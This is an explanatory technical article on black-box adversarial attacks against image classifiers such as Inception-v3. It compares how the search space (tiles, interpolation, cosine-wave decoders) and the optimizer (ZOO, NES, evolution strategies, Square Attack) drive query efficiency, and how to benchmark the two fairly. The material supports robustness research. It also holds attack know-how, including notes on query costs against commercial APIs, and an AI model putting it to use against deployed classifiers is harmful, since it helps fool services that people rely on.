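# Search space or optimizer: what makes black-box attacks on image classifiers query-efficient

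## How a query-limited attack works, and the two parts under comparison

A black-box adversarial attack makes a small change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker cannot see the classifier's weights or architecture and must find the change using only the classifier's answers to submitted images, called queries. Each query takes time and often costs money, so researchers rank these attacks largely by how few queries they need. That number depends on which changes the attacker may try and how the attack uses the answers so far to pick the next one. Many of the attacks that reduced the number of queries altered both parts at once, which makes it hard to tell which part was responsible.

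### Images, limits and access

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a probability for every class it can recognise. Inception-v3, a neural network that many researchers use as their target, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and sorts the images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length that changes the predicted class when added to the image but leaves the picture looking much the same to a person.

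Two definitions of a "small" perturbation are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.05 allows each of the 268,203 values in an Inception-v3 image to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the values share one limit. An ℓ2 limit of 5 allows a change of about 0.01 to every value in the same image, or a change of 0.2 to 625 values and none to the rest.

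The choice of norm affects which small step is best. Under ℓ∞, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the best small step changes every value by the maximum allowed, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient (the rates at which the loss changes with each value). Under ℓ2, the best small step is proportional to the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, build their attacks on these two steps. Instead of working within a fixed limit, other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that still produces a wrong label. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, call the first kind a constraint perturbation and the second an optimized one.

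An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a class the attacker chose in advance. A common loss for an untargeted attack is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. For a targeted attack, it is the log-probability of the target minus that of its strongest rival. Either loss turns positive exactly when the attack succeeds. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses logarithms because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which masks changes in the others. In one of its examples, Inception-v3 assigns a photograph of a bagel 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine", the strongest wrong class, and 0.0006% for "grand piano". The loss therefore starts at −4.4 for an untargeted attack and at −12.0 for one targeting "grand piano", so the targeted attack starts further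 from success.

The information a query returns matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and computes the gradient directly. A score-based attacker sees only the class probabilities or the raw scores behind them, and a label-only attacker sees only the predicted class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when it gets less information, keeping the target network, the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and the targeted goal the same. The attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The last figure is more than two hundred times the first, so a query count means little without knowing which kind of access it assumes.

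### The decoder and the optimizer

Write x for the image, y for its true class, L for the attack loss and Q for the query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image. Let z be the list of variables that the attacker actually adjusts, and D the map that turns z into a full-size perturbation. The score-based, untargeted problem is then:

maximise L(x + D(z), y) over z,

subject to ‖D(z)‖ ≤ ε, every value of x + D(z) between 0 and 1, and at most Q queries.

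In a targeted attack, the chosen class replaces y. The map D is the decoder, a name from *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018). It determines the search space, the set of perturbations the attack can produce. If D copies z, there is one variable per colour value and the search space is every perturbation within the limit. Chen and colleagues had already included a D in their formula. Theirs enlarges a 32 × 32 × 3 array to full size by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring grid values, and this reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.

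The optimizer is the rule that chooses each z. The attacker's program builds x + D(z), submits it, and returns the resulting loss to the optimizer, which uses it to choose the next z. The optimizer doesn't need to handle pixels, so the search space or the optimizer can be changed without changing the other.

The search space and the optimizer interact through the number of variables. The simplest way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences. The attacker raises one variable slightly and queries, lowers it and queries again, then divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two points. This takes two queries per variable, so a single gradient needs 536,406 queries over the pixels of an Inception-v3 image and 6,144 over the 3,072 variables. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for Clarifai, a commercial image service. At that rate the first gradient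 costs about $1,290 and the second about $15, and an attack may take hundreds of such steps.

An attack can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a random fifth of the gradient's entries their correct sign and the rest a random sign, then took one step with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. An attack can therefore save queries by estimating only part of the gradient, and both the decoder and the optimizer influence which part.

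The search space can change while the optimizer stays the same. For example, in a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, z has 16 entries if each pixel is perturbed separately. Tiling gives every pixel in a square block the same perturbation value, so with tiles of 2 × 2 pixels, z has 4 entries. Finite differences work the same way in both cases, using two queries per entry, so each gradient estimate takes 32 queries over pixels and 8 over tiles.

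The optimizer can also change while the tiles stay the same. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method in the label-access experiment above, draws a random vector with four entries and queries a small step along it in both directions. It repeats this for many vectors and averages them, weighting each by the difference in loss it produced. Another option is a vertex search, which changes every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε. One version starts with all four tiles at −ε, flips them one at a time and keeps each flip that raises the loss, so a full pass takes five queries. Over single pixels, the same pass takes 17 queries, and there are 65,536 possible sign patterns instead of 16.

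Changing all the pixels in a tile together can raise the loss less than changing each pixel separately. Suppose the gradient entries inside one tile are 3, 1, 2 and −2. Setting the whole tile to +ε raises the loss by about 4ε, while choosing the sign for each pixel would raise it by about 8ε. If the entries are 2, −2, 1 and −1, they cancel, so changing the whole tile has no first-order effect on the loss, while choosing each sign separately would raise it by about 6ε. Whether tiling is worthwhile therefore depends on how similar neighbouring gradient entries are.

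The bagel image shows the drawback of a small search space on a real network. Chen and colleagues could not make Inception-v3 mislabel the image at all within the 32 × 32 × 3 space. They got the label "grand piano" only by enlarging the space in stages, to 64 × 64 × 3 and then to 128 × 128 × 3. Without the staged enlargement, the attack did not succeed within the same 20,000 iterations.

### From ZOO to the reduced-space attacks of 2018 to 2020

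ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) combined an optimizer with a reduced search space. It estimated slopes one variable at a time, and its ImageNet attacks began in the 32 × 32 × 3 space, where 88.9% of untargeted attacks on 150 images succeeded within 1,500 iterations of 256 queries each. In April 2018 Ilyas and colleagues replaced single variables with the random directions of NES and searched the full pixel space. AutoZOOM, also from 2018, combined random directions with a decoder. In July Ilyas and colleagues introduced both tiling and a bandit optimizer, which carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. In September *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricted two existing optimizers to the low-frequency DCT space, which consists of slowly varying cosine waves. Queries fell about twofold for NES and about fourfold for the boundary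 attack, a label-only method that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. In December *Guessing Smart* (2018) gave the boundary attack a similar preference for smooth patterns by drawing its steps from Perlin noise, a random texture. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared a genetic attack (GenAttack), two vertex searches (Parsimonious and Square), a gradient-estimating attack (Frank-Wolfe) and a new attack of its own. Each of the four earlier attacks kept the decoder its authors had recommended, so the ranking compares combinations of optimizer and decoder.

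### Three possible answers

When an attack with a new search space and a new optimizer beats an older attack, the result doesn't show which part was responsible. Tu and colleagues went further than most towards separating the two. They kept ZOO's bilinear decoder and reduced dimension but replaced its variable-by-variable estimates with a random direction at each step. On 50 ImageNet images with random target classes, the mean number of queries to the first success fell from 2,226,405 to 14,229, and the success rate rose from 76% to 100%. They also ran the new optimizer without a decoder, over all the pixels, and on ImageNet it could not succeed within 200,000 queries. Either comparison can mislead on its own, since the first suggests that the optimizer made the difference and the second suggests that the search space did. Neither includes the fourth combination, ZOO's optimizer over all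 the pixels.

A crossed comparison runs each of several optimizers in each of several search spaces. Suppose an old attack takes 8,000 queries with its optimizer working over pixels, and a new attack takes 1,000 with a different optimizer working over tiles. To tell whether this eightfold reduction comes from the optimizer, the search space or both together, we also need results for the old optimizer over tiles and the new one over pixels. The figures below are invented to show three possible results for those two combinations.

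| Source of the gain | Old optimizer, pixels | Old optimizer, tiles | New optimizer, pixels | New optimizer, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the space | 8,000 | 1,250 | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| Mostly the optimizer | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| A gain that needs both | 8,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

If the gain comes mostly from the search space, a good space should help almost any optimizer by a similar factor, and an old optimizer that searches over tiles should come close to the new attack. Some theory supports this. For attacks that estimate gradients, Tu and colleagues cite a convergence rate of order √(d/T), where d is the number of variables and T the number of steps. Holding the error steady requires T to grow in proportion to d, so going from 268,203 variables to 3,072 would cut the number of steps by a factor of 87. The reduction in practice will probably be smaller, because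 the rate is a worst-case bound and doesn't account for the information the decoder discards.

"The space" is also ambiguous, because a space can help by having few dimensions or by containing effective perturbations. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) attributes the benefit to low frequencies rather than to the reduced number of dimensions, and reports a significant benefit only against defended models. Its evidence comes from gradient-based attacks rather than query counts, so the finding may not apply to query-limited attacks. If it does, searching 3,072 arbitrary directions should work clearly worse than searching 3,072 low-frequency ones.

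If the optimizer is mainly responsible for query efficiency, the better optimizer should need fewer queries in every search space, including full pixel space, and switching from pixels to tiles should change each optimizer's query count only modestly. A new optimizer that needs fewer queries than its rival when searching over tiles, but not when searching over pixels, would be evidence against this explanation.

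The third answer predicts that tiles will help one optimizer a great deal and another hardly at all. This could happen with methods that build a model of the loss. BOBYQA, which Ughi and colleagues adapted for their attack, fits a quadratic surface to the query results so far and moves to its lowest point. Its memory use grows at least with the square of the number of variables, so it can't run on all the pixels of an ImageNet photograph at once. For such a method, the share of the gain due to each part depends on which part one changes first. In the last row of the table, whichever part one changes first accounts for a factor of 1.14, and the other accounts for a factor of 7.

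## Making two attacks comparable: budgets, success criteria and query counts

A crossed comparison separates the search space from the optimizer only if nothing else differs between the runs. At least ten conditions can change a query count: the attacked model, the test images, the pixel scale, the norm and its limit ε, the attacker's goal, the query budget, the loss, the starting perturbation, the amount of tuning, and any data or networks the attacker has besides the target's answers. To judge how much each one matters, we first need a fair measure of how many queries an attack needs. The usual measure, the average query count, often leaves out the images on which the attack failed.

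### Charging for failures

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) runs 29 query-based attacks in one shared codebase and reports each attack's success rate and its average query count over the images it successfully attacks. An attack that fails on difficult images can therefore show a lower average than one that eventually succeeds on them.

The failure-adjusted mean corrects for this by charging each failed attack the full budget. If p is the success rate, m the mean number of queries over the successes and Q the budget, then:

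failure-adjusted mean = p × m + (1 − p) × Q.

The correction changes the ranking of attacks in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019). The paper reports untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table compares two of its evolution strategies, which improve a perturbation by random variation and selection, with Parsimonious, an older vertex search. The tile counts are apparently per side of the image.

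| Attack | Mean queries | Success rate | Failure-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES, 30 tiles | 466 | 95.2% | 924 |
| CMA-ES, 50 tiles | 630 | 99.2% | 705 |
| Parsimonious | 702 | 98.4% | 851 |

For the first row, the adjusted mean is 0.952 × 466 + 0.048 × 10,000, or 444 + 480 = 924 queries. The Cauchy strategy has the lowest reported mean but the highest adjusted mean, more than half of which comes from the 4.8% of images on which it failed.

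The calculation assumes that the reported means cover successes only. Meunier and colleagues don't state this, but their figures rule out counting each failure as the full budget. If they had done so, the Cauchy strategy's failures alone would have added 480 queries to its mean, which is reported as 466. Plain random search with 30 tiles is an even clearer case. It averages 568 queries, fewer than CMA-ES or Parsimonious in the table, but succeeds on only 37.9% of the images, so its adjusted mean is about 6,425. Its reported median of 6 queries is also misleading, because the attack failed on more than half the images and the median over all of them is therefore the full budget.

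How many queries to count for a failure is partly a matter of choice. The failed images would have needed more than 10,000 queries, and perhaps no number would have been enough. With the success rates in the table, the Cauchy strategy comes first if each failure counts as fewer than about 4,500 queries and last if it counts as more than about 7,700. Zheng and colleagues divide the average by the success rate when they compare how hard different models are to attack, which amounts to counting each failure as only the average number of queries for a success. This gives 489, 635 and 713 for the three rows and does not change their original order.

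The budget affects both kinds of mean. Suppose an attack needs 200 queries on each of 90 images and 8,000 on each of another 10. With a budget of 5,000, it succeeds on 90% of the images, and the mean over its successes is 200. With a budget of 10,000, it succeeds on all of them, and that mean rises to 980. The adjusted mean also rises, from 680 to 980, so it is only comparable between attacks that had the same budget.

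Plotting success rate against queries removes the need to choose a single budget. The adjusted mean is the area above that curve, up to Q. Two attacks' curves can cross, as they probably do here. Half of the Cauchy strategy's successes came within 60 queries, and half of CMA-ES's came within 259. An attacker limited to 100 queries per image would probably do better with the Cauchy strategy, but one allowed 10,000 would do better with CMA-ES.

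### The model, the images and the perturbation limit

The choice of target network can matter more than the choice of attack. The Cauchy strategy with 30 tiles has an adjusted mean of 924 on Inception-v3, 202 on ResNet-50 and 86 on VGG-16. With 50 tiles the figures are 766, 257 and 97, so the finer grid is better on Inception-v3 and worse on the other two. Inception-v3 also takes larger images, 299 pixels wide instead of 224, so the same number of tiles gives larger tiles. A paper that tests a new search space on one network and quotes an older attack's result on another can't separate the effect of the search space from the effect of the network.

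The number of test images determines how small a difference the comparison can detect. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and found that average results varied little between sets and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although results for single images varied widely. With 100 images, a true success rate of 95.2% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. At a budget of 10,000 queries, an error of that size shifts the adjusted mean by about 200 queries, more than the gap between CMA-ES and Parsimonious. The 50 images in Tu and colleagues' comparison of AutoZOOM with ZOO were enough to detect a difference of more than a hundredfold, but would be too few to detect one of 20%.

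Some images resist nearly every attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the images' distance from the model's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. Two attacks should therefore run on the same images, so that neither gets more of the difficult ones, and both should skip images that the model already misclassifies. The ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench classifies 76.13% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so counting the rest as successes would give an attack a success rate of nearly 24% before its first query.

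An ε value has meaning only relative to the pixel scale. Meunier and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1. If another program scales them from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows half as large a change, equivalent to 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale. Such a mismatch could have a large effect, since the adjusted mean for CMA-ES with 50 tiles rises from 705 at ε = 0.05 to 1,211 at 0.03 and 3,504 at 0.01.

Papers also deliberately choose different limits. Zheng and colleagues use 0.03 for their main ℓ∞ results. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks that includes its own experiments, uses 16/255 (about 0.063) by default. The limit can change the measured gap between two attacks. The adjusted mean for CMA-ES is 17% below that for Parsimonious at ε = 0.05, but only 4% below at 0.01. At the larger limit of 32/255, Zheng and colleagues found that every score-based attack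 they tested reached 100% success except NES, which reached 79%, so success rates at that limit hardly distinguish the attacks.

Changing the norm can put one of the attacks at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, including some designed for only one of the two. A poor result under the other norm may be due to the adaptation rather than the original search space or optimizer.

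A small difference between two attacks can become large when the attacks are targeted. In untargeted attacks with 50 tiles, the adjusted means are 766 for the Cauchy strategy and 705 for CMA-ES. Meunier and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 100,000 queries. There, the Cauchy strategy had an adjusted mean of about 24,900 and failed on 16.8% of the images, while CMA-ES had an adjusted mean of 6,662 and never failed. Two targeted results may also differ in how the experimenter picked the target. Meunier and colleagues chose a wrong class at random, while Zheng and colleagues took the class in the middle of the model's ranking for that image.

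### The loss as a third factor

An optimizer measures a perturbation only by its loss, so an improvement that comes from changing the loss can be mistaken for a better optimizer. Meunier and colleagues tried two losses. The first is the cross-entropy loss, −log P(y), which rises as P(y), the probability of the true class, falls. The second, adapted from a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, is the untargeted loss defined earlier, but with probabilities instead of their logarithms.

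The two losses can rank perturbations differently. Suppose one perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.40 and spreads the rest over many classes, so that the strongest wrong class has 0.05. Another leaves the true class at 0.45 but raises one wrong class to 0.44. Cross-entropy ranks the first higher, at 0.92 against 0.80. The second loss ranks the other perturbation higher, at −0.01 against −0.35, and that perturbation is much closer to changing the label.

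With the Cauchy strategy and 50 tiles, switching from cross-entropy to the second loss reduced the mean from 510 queries to 347 and raised the success rate from 97.3% to 98.8%. The search space and the optimizer were the same in both runs. CMA-ES improved by less, from 630 queries and 99.2% to 491 and 99.4%. The failure-adjusted means are:

| Optimizer, 50 tiles | Cross-entropy | Second loss | Gain from the loss |
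|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 766 | 463 | 1.66× |
| CMA-ES | 705 | 548 | 1.29× |

CMA-ES is the better optimizer under cross-entropy but the worse one under the second loss. Meunier and colleagues describe the results for the two losses as similar, which is true of the success rates but not of these query counts. For the Cauchy strategy, changing the loss made more difference than going from 30 to 50 tiles, which reduced the adjusted mean from 924 to 766 under cross-entropy.

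The same paper gives no result for Parsimonious with the second loss. Comparing its 851 with the Cauchy strategy's 463 would credit the evolution strategy with a gain that comes partly from the loss. We don't know how much comes from the loss, because its effect varied between optimizers. For a version of CMA-ES that searches only the corners of the ℓ∞ limit, with 30 tiles, the second loss slightly worsened the adjusted mean, from 644 to 672.

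### Starting points, tuning and outside data

Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack, a vertex search that begins with random noise, succeeded on about 35% of images at its first query in an untargeted test on Inception-v3. The attack chooses that query before the optimizer has any feedback from the target, so these successes come from the search space and the way the attack draws its first perturbation.

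Meunier and colleagues saw the same effect with random tiles, each set to +ε or −ε. They suggest that it partly explains their low query counts, because the first queries of an evolution strategy are close to random search. If one optimizer starts from such noise and the other starts from the unmodified image, the first gains an advantage from its starting point. Giving both the same starting perturbation removes this advantage. It also helps to report the success rate at the first query, which shows how many images were left for the optimizer.

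Tuning can favour whichever attack gets more of it. Meunier and colleagues left their optimizers at the default settings of Nevergrad, the software library they used, but reported two tile counts for each of their own methods and one result for Parsimonious. For the Cauchy strategy under cross-entropy, picking the better tile count afterwards lowers the adjusted mean by 17%. Zheng and colleagues use the settings recommended in each attack's original paper where these exist, and otherwise search for values that work on the dataset and model being tested. This rule is transparent, but it still helps attacks whose inventors had already tuned them for a similar test. A stricter comparison would allow every combination of space and optimizer the same number of trial settings, and choose among them on images outside the final test.

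A baseline can also be weak because the code doesn't work as expected. Suya and colleagues tried to run a Bayesian-optimization attack by Ru and colleagues, which had higher reported success rates than a similar attack they had available. The published code ran extremely slowly, its attacks failed, and Ru and colleagues did not answer questions about it. Suya and colleagues therefore used the similar attack, and found that Square Attack beat it on both queries and running time. That comparison doesn't measure how Ru and colleagues' method would have done.

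Even with working code, the choice of baseline can hide the fact that two attacks rank differently under different budgets. In the label-only setting, a Bayesian attack did better than the random-search attack RayS when both had few queries, but RayS had the higher success rate for the same computing time. The Bayesian attack's original paper did not compare the two, although RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier.

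The largest distortion that Suya and colleagues measured came from comparing an attack that used surrogate models with one that did not. Surrogates are networks trained for a similar task, and an attacker who has them can compute their gradients without querying the target. ODS-RGF uses these gradients to choose its search directions, and the paper that introduced it reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial images for the surrogates, submitted those to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which this failed.

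| Attack | Uses surrogates | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 2,317 | 100% |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 1,242 | 97.7% |
| Square Attack after surrogates | Yes | 117 | 100% |

The newer attack's advantage over plain Square Attack was less than twofold, but when Square Attack was given the same information, it needed less than a tenth of the newer attack's queries. Outside data can also affect comparisons of search spaces. One version of AutoZOOM, for example, uses a decoder trained on unlabelled images. If it beats bilinear interpolation, the gain may come from those images, in which case an attacker without them would not get it.

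Comparing two attacks that receive different outputs from the target can mislead in either direction. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a targeted setting where the attacker sees only the top class and its probability. The adapted attack did much better than a version of NES designed for that setting, but SignFlip, a label-only attack, did better than both over most of the range up to 100,000 queries. Beating the established attack for a given kind of access is therefore weak evidence that an attack is query-efficient, unless it has also been compared with a method that uses less information.

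### Separating the two parts with four runs

A shared codebase solves many of these problems. BlackboxBench divides each query-based attack into four blocks, which choose a starting point, query the model, generate the next perturbation and decide whether to accept it. Zheng and colleagues can then keep the images, budget and limit the same and change only the core of the attack. The May 2025 version of their paper covers attacks published up to 2023. In its score-based results, attacks that use surrogate models do best, and MCG ranks first. Square Attack is the best of the random searches, and SignHunter, which flips the signs of whole image regions, is the best of the gradient estimators.

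This ranking still doesn't separate the search space from the optimizer, because both sit in the block that generates the perturbation. One of the random searches, PPBA, works in a low-frequency cosine space with its own rule for sampling directions, and the benchmark scores the combination. To separate the two we need four runs under matched conditions. The failure-adjusted means below are invented:

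| | Pixels | Tiles | Gain from tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2× |
| New optimizer | 4,000 | 500 | 8× |
| Gain from new optimizer | 1.5× | 6× | |

Switching from the old optimizer over pixels to the new one over tiles reduces the number of queries by a factor of 12. As in the earlier example of a gain that needs both parts, the share credited to each change depends on which we make first. If we switch to tiles first, they account for a factor of 2 and the optimizer for a factor of 6. If we switch the optimizer first, it accounts for a factor of 1.5 and tiles for a factor of 8.

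The difference comes from the interaction, the gain from tiles under the new optimizer divided by the gain under the old one. Here it is 8 / 2 = 4, and the optimizer's gains give the same ratio, 6 / 1.5 = 4. The full reduction is the product of the two separate gains and the interaction, 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12. An interaction of 1 would mean that the order made no difference. Averaging over the two orders with geometric means gives √(2 × 8) = 4 for the space and √(1.5 × 6) = 3 for the optimizer. This is a reasonable convention, but neither average equals a gain measured in the four runs.

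An interaction below 1 means that the two gains overlap. Suppose the old optimizer again needs 6,000 queries over pixels but only 1,000 over tiles, while the new one needs 1,500 over pixels and 750 over tiles. Alone, tiles reduce the query count by a factor of 6 and the new optimizer reduces it by a factor of 4, but together they reduce it by a factor of 8 instead of 24. Two papers that each introduce one of these changes could both report a large, real improvement that mostly disappears when the changes are combined.

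The size of the interaction also depends on whether we compare query counts by ratio or by difference. In the table, tiles save 3,000 queries under the old optimizer and 3,500 under the new one. Measured as a difference, the interaction is only 500 queries out of a total saving of 5,500, so the two parts look nearly independent. Ratios are appropriate for claims that an attack is several times more efficient, but an attacker who pays for each query will care about the difference. A study should choose which measure to use before seeing the results.

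Failures can also distort the interaction, because no cell can exceed the budget. Suppose the old optimizer would need 24,000 queries over pixels and the other three cells are as in the table. Tiles would then give a factor of 8 under either optimizer, so there would be no interaction. If the budget were 10,000 and every attack with the old optimizer over pixels failed, that cell would be recorded as 10,000 and the gain from tiles would appear to be 3.3. The budget alone would create an apparent interaction of 2.4. This can easily happen in practice, because attacks fail most often in full pixel space. Tu and colleagues' ImageNet run without a decoder never succeeded, so it gives only a lower limit on how many queries the decoder saved.

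## Building a smaller search space: tiles, interpolation, cosine waves and learned decoders

Most decoders in these attacks are linear and compute the perturbation as D(z) = Az, where A is a fixed matrix with one row per pixel value and one column per variable. Each column is a pattern the size of the image, and the perturbation is the sum of these patterns, weighted by the entries of z. The patterns are single pixel values in full pixel space, square blocks in tiling, smooth bumps in bilinear interpolation and waves in the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The attacker computes D(z) without querying the target.

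The variable counts below are for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, the input size of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Such an image has 150,528 pixel values.

### Tiles and random pixel groups

With tiles of k × k pixels, each colour channel has one variable per tile. If i and j number the rows and columns from 0, and c is the colour, then:

D(z)[i, j, c] = z[⌊i/k⌋, ⌊j/k⌋, c],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels give 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 variables, a sixteenth of the full number. If k doesn't divide the width of the image, the last tiles in each row and column are narrower.

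"Tiling" can also mean repeating one patch. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) optimizes a small patch and repeats it across the image. An 8 × 8 × 3 patch has 192 variables and can contain fine detail, but that detail is the same everywhere. Dividing the image into uniform blocks of 8 × 8 pixels allows variation across the image but requires 2,352 variables.

Random pixel groups use the same number of variables as tiles but give up smoothness. The attacker shuffles the 150,528 pixel values, splits them into 9,408 groups of 16 and changes each group together. As with tiles, each row of A contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but the perturbation looks like fine noise. If the 16 gradient entries in a group have equal size and independent random signs, changing the group together raises the loss, on average, by only about 20% as much as choosing each sign separately.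 Running the same optimizer over both random groups and tiles would show how much of the benefit of tiles comes from their smoothness.

Ughi and colleagues write that several articles found high-frequency patterns, the kind that random groups produce, to be the most effective, which conflicts with the low-frequency results described earlier. They nevertheless chose tiles for their BOBYQA attack, after preliminary experiments that also covered random groups and linear interpolation. They also state that GenAttack uses a form of random grouping, but *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes bilinear resizing. An attack's own paper or code is a safer source for its search space than a later comparison.

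### Interpolated grids

Upsampling enlarges a small grid of variables to the size of the image. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives each pixel the value of the closest grid point, which is the same as tiling when the image width is a multiple of the grid width.

Bilinear upsampling blends the four surrounding grid points. For a pixel that lies a fraction s of the way from grid row a to row a + 1, and a fraction t of the way from column b to column b + 1:

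D(z) = (1 − s)(1 − t) z[a, b] + (1 − s)t z[a, b + 1] + s(1 − t) z[a + 1, b] + st z[a + 1, b + 1].

Bicubic upsampling fits smoother curves through a 4 × 4 neighbourhood, so each pixel depends on 16 grid points. The interpolation method doesn't affect the number of variables, so a 56 × 56 grid in three colours has 9,408 under all three.

Published sizes can be ambiguous here too. Alzantot and colleagues give the reduced dimension of their ImageNet attack as d′ = 96, which is probably the width of the grid. The attack would then have 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 variables, about a tenth of the pixel values in an Inception-v3 image. If 96 were the total number of variables, each colour would have 32, which can't form a square grid.

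### Low-frequency cosine waves

The DCT writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. To build a low-frequency perturbation, the attacker fills a d × d array with zeros, where d is the image width, and puts the variables in the m × m corner that holds the slowest waves. An inverse DCT then turns the array into pixel values. For one colour channel:

D(z)[i₁, i₂] = Σ N(j₁) N(j₂) z[j₁, j₂] cos(π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d) cos(π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d).

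The sum runs over j₁ and j₂ from 0 to m − 1. The scaling factors N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for all other j make the waves orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest. The cutoff ratio is r = m/d, so three colours give 3(rd)² variables.

Wave number j completes j/2 cycles across the image. With r = 1/8, the fastest of the 28 waves in each direction completes 13.5 cycles in 224 pixels, so its light and dark stripes are each about 8 pixels wide. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels have a similar level of detail and exactly the same number of variables:

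| Grid points or waves per side | Tile width in pixels | DCT cutoff ratio | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 1 | 150,528 |
| 112 | 2 | 1/2 | 37,632 |
| 56 | 4 | 1/4 | 9,408 |
| 28 | 8 | 1/8 | 2,352 |
| 14 | 16 | 1/16 | 588 |
| 7 | 32 | 1/32 | 147 |

Papers write the cutoff differently. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, uses r for the reduction factor, so its r = 4 corresponds to 1/4 in the table. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) keeps "the first 1/8th of all frequencies", which leaves 2,352 variables if it means an eighth per side, as in the table, or 18,816 if it means an eighth of the total.

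The best cutoff also depends on the optimizer. In their 2018 paper on low-frequency perturbations, Guo and colleagues used r = 1/2 for NES on every image and found that the attack was not very sensitive to r. The boundary attack was sensitive enough that they selected r separately for each image, from values between 1/32 and 1/4. A comparison that uses the same cutoff for both optimizers could put one of them at a disadvantage.

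An attack can also favour smooth patterns without excluding the rest, as *Guessing Smart* does with Perlin noise. The noise has no fixed list of variables, so we can't give it a row in the table. The attack's search space is better described by the probability of drawing each pattern.

### Staying within the norm limit

Tiles and random groups satisfy the ℓ∞ limit if every entry of z lies between −ε and ε, because each pixel's change equals one of those entries. They can also reach corners of the ℓ∞ box (the set of all perturbations within the limit), where every pixel changes by exactly the maximum. In every space, the attacker must clip the finished image to valid pixel values, which reduces the change in very dark or very bright pixels.

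Bilinear interpolation satisfies the limit too, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, but it reaches few of the corners. If two neighbouring grid points are set to +ε and −ε with four pixels between them, the pixels change by 0.75ε, 0.25ε, −0.25ε and −0.75ε, which is on average only half of the allowed change. The attacker can recover the rest by setting the grid points to ±4ε and clipping every pixel to the limit. But small changes to z then have no effect on the clipped pixels, so the optimizer gets less information.

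Bicubic interpolation can exceed the limit ε because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between two grid points, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along a row. Grid values of −ε, ε, ε and −ε then produce a change of 1.25ε, so the attacker has to clip or rescale the result.

Cosine waves make this problem worse. A single wave that varies in both directions has an average change of about 41% of its peak, so scaling the peak down to ε leaves more than half of the allowance unused. A sum of many waves with random weights has rarer and sharper peaks, and after scaling its average change is roughly a fifth of ε. Clipping instead of scaling gives larger changes but adds sharp edges, so the result is no longer strictly low-frequency. Guo and colleagues clip in their low-frequency version of NES. Comparing tiles with cosine waves under ℓ∞ therefore also compares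 how much of the limit each perturbation uses.

Cosine waves are the simplest case under the ℓ2 norm because they are orthonormal, so D(z) has the same length as z. With k × k tiles, each variable appears in k² pixels, so D(z) is k times as long as z. For 4 × 4 tiles, an ℓ2 limit of 5 on D(z) becomes a limit of 1.25 on z. With bilinear interpolation, neighbouring bumps overlap, so the ratio between the two lengths varies with z and the attacker has to measure the length of D(z) directly.

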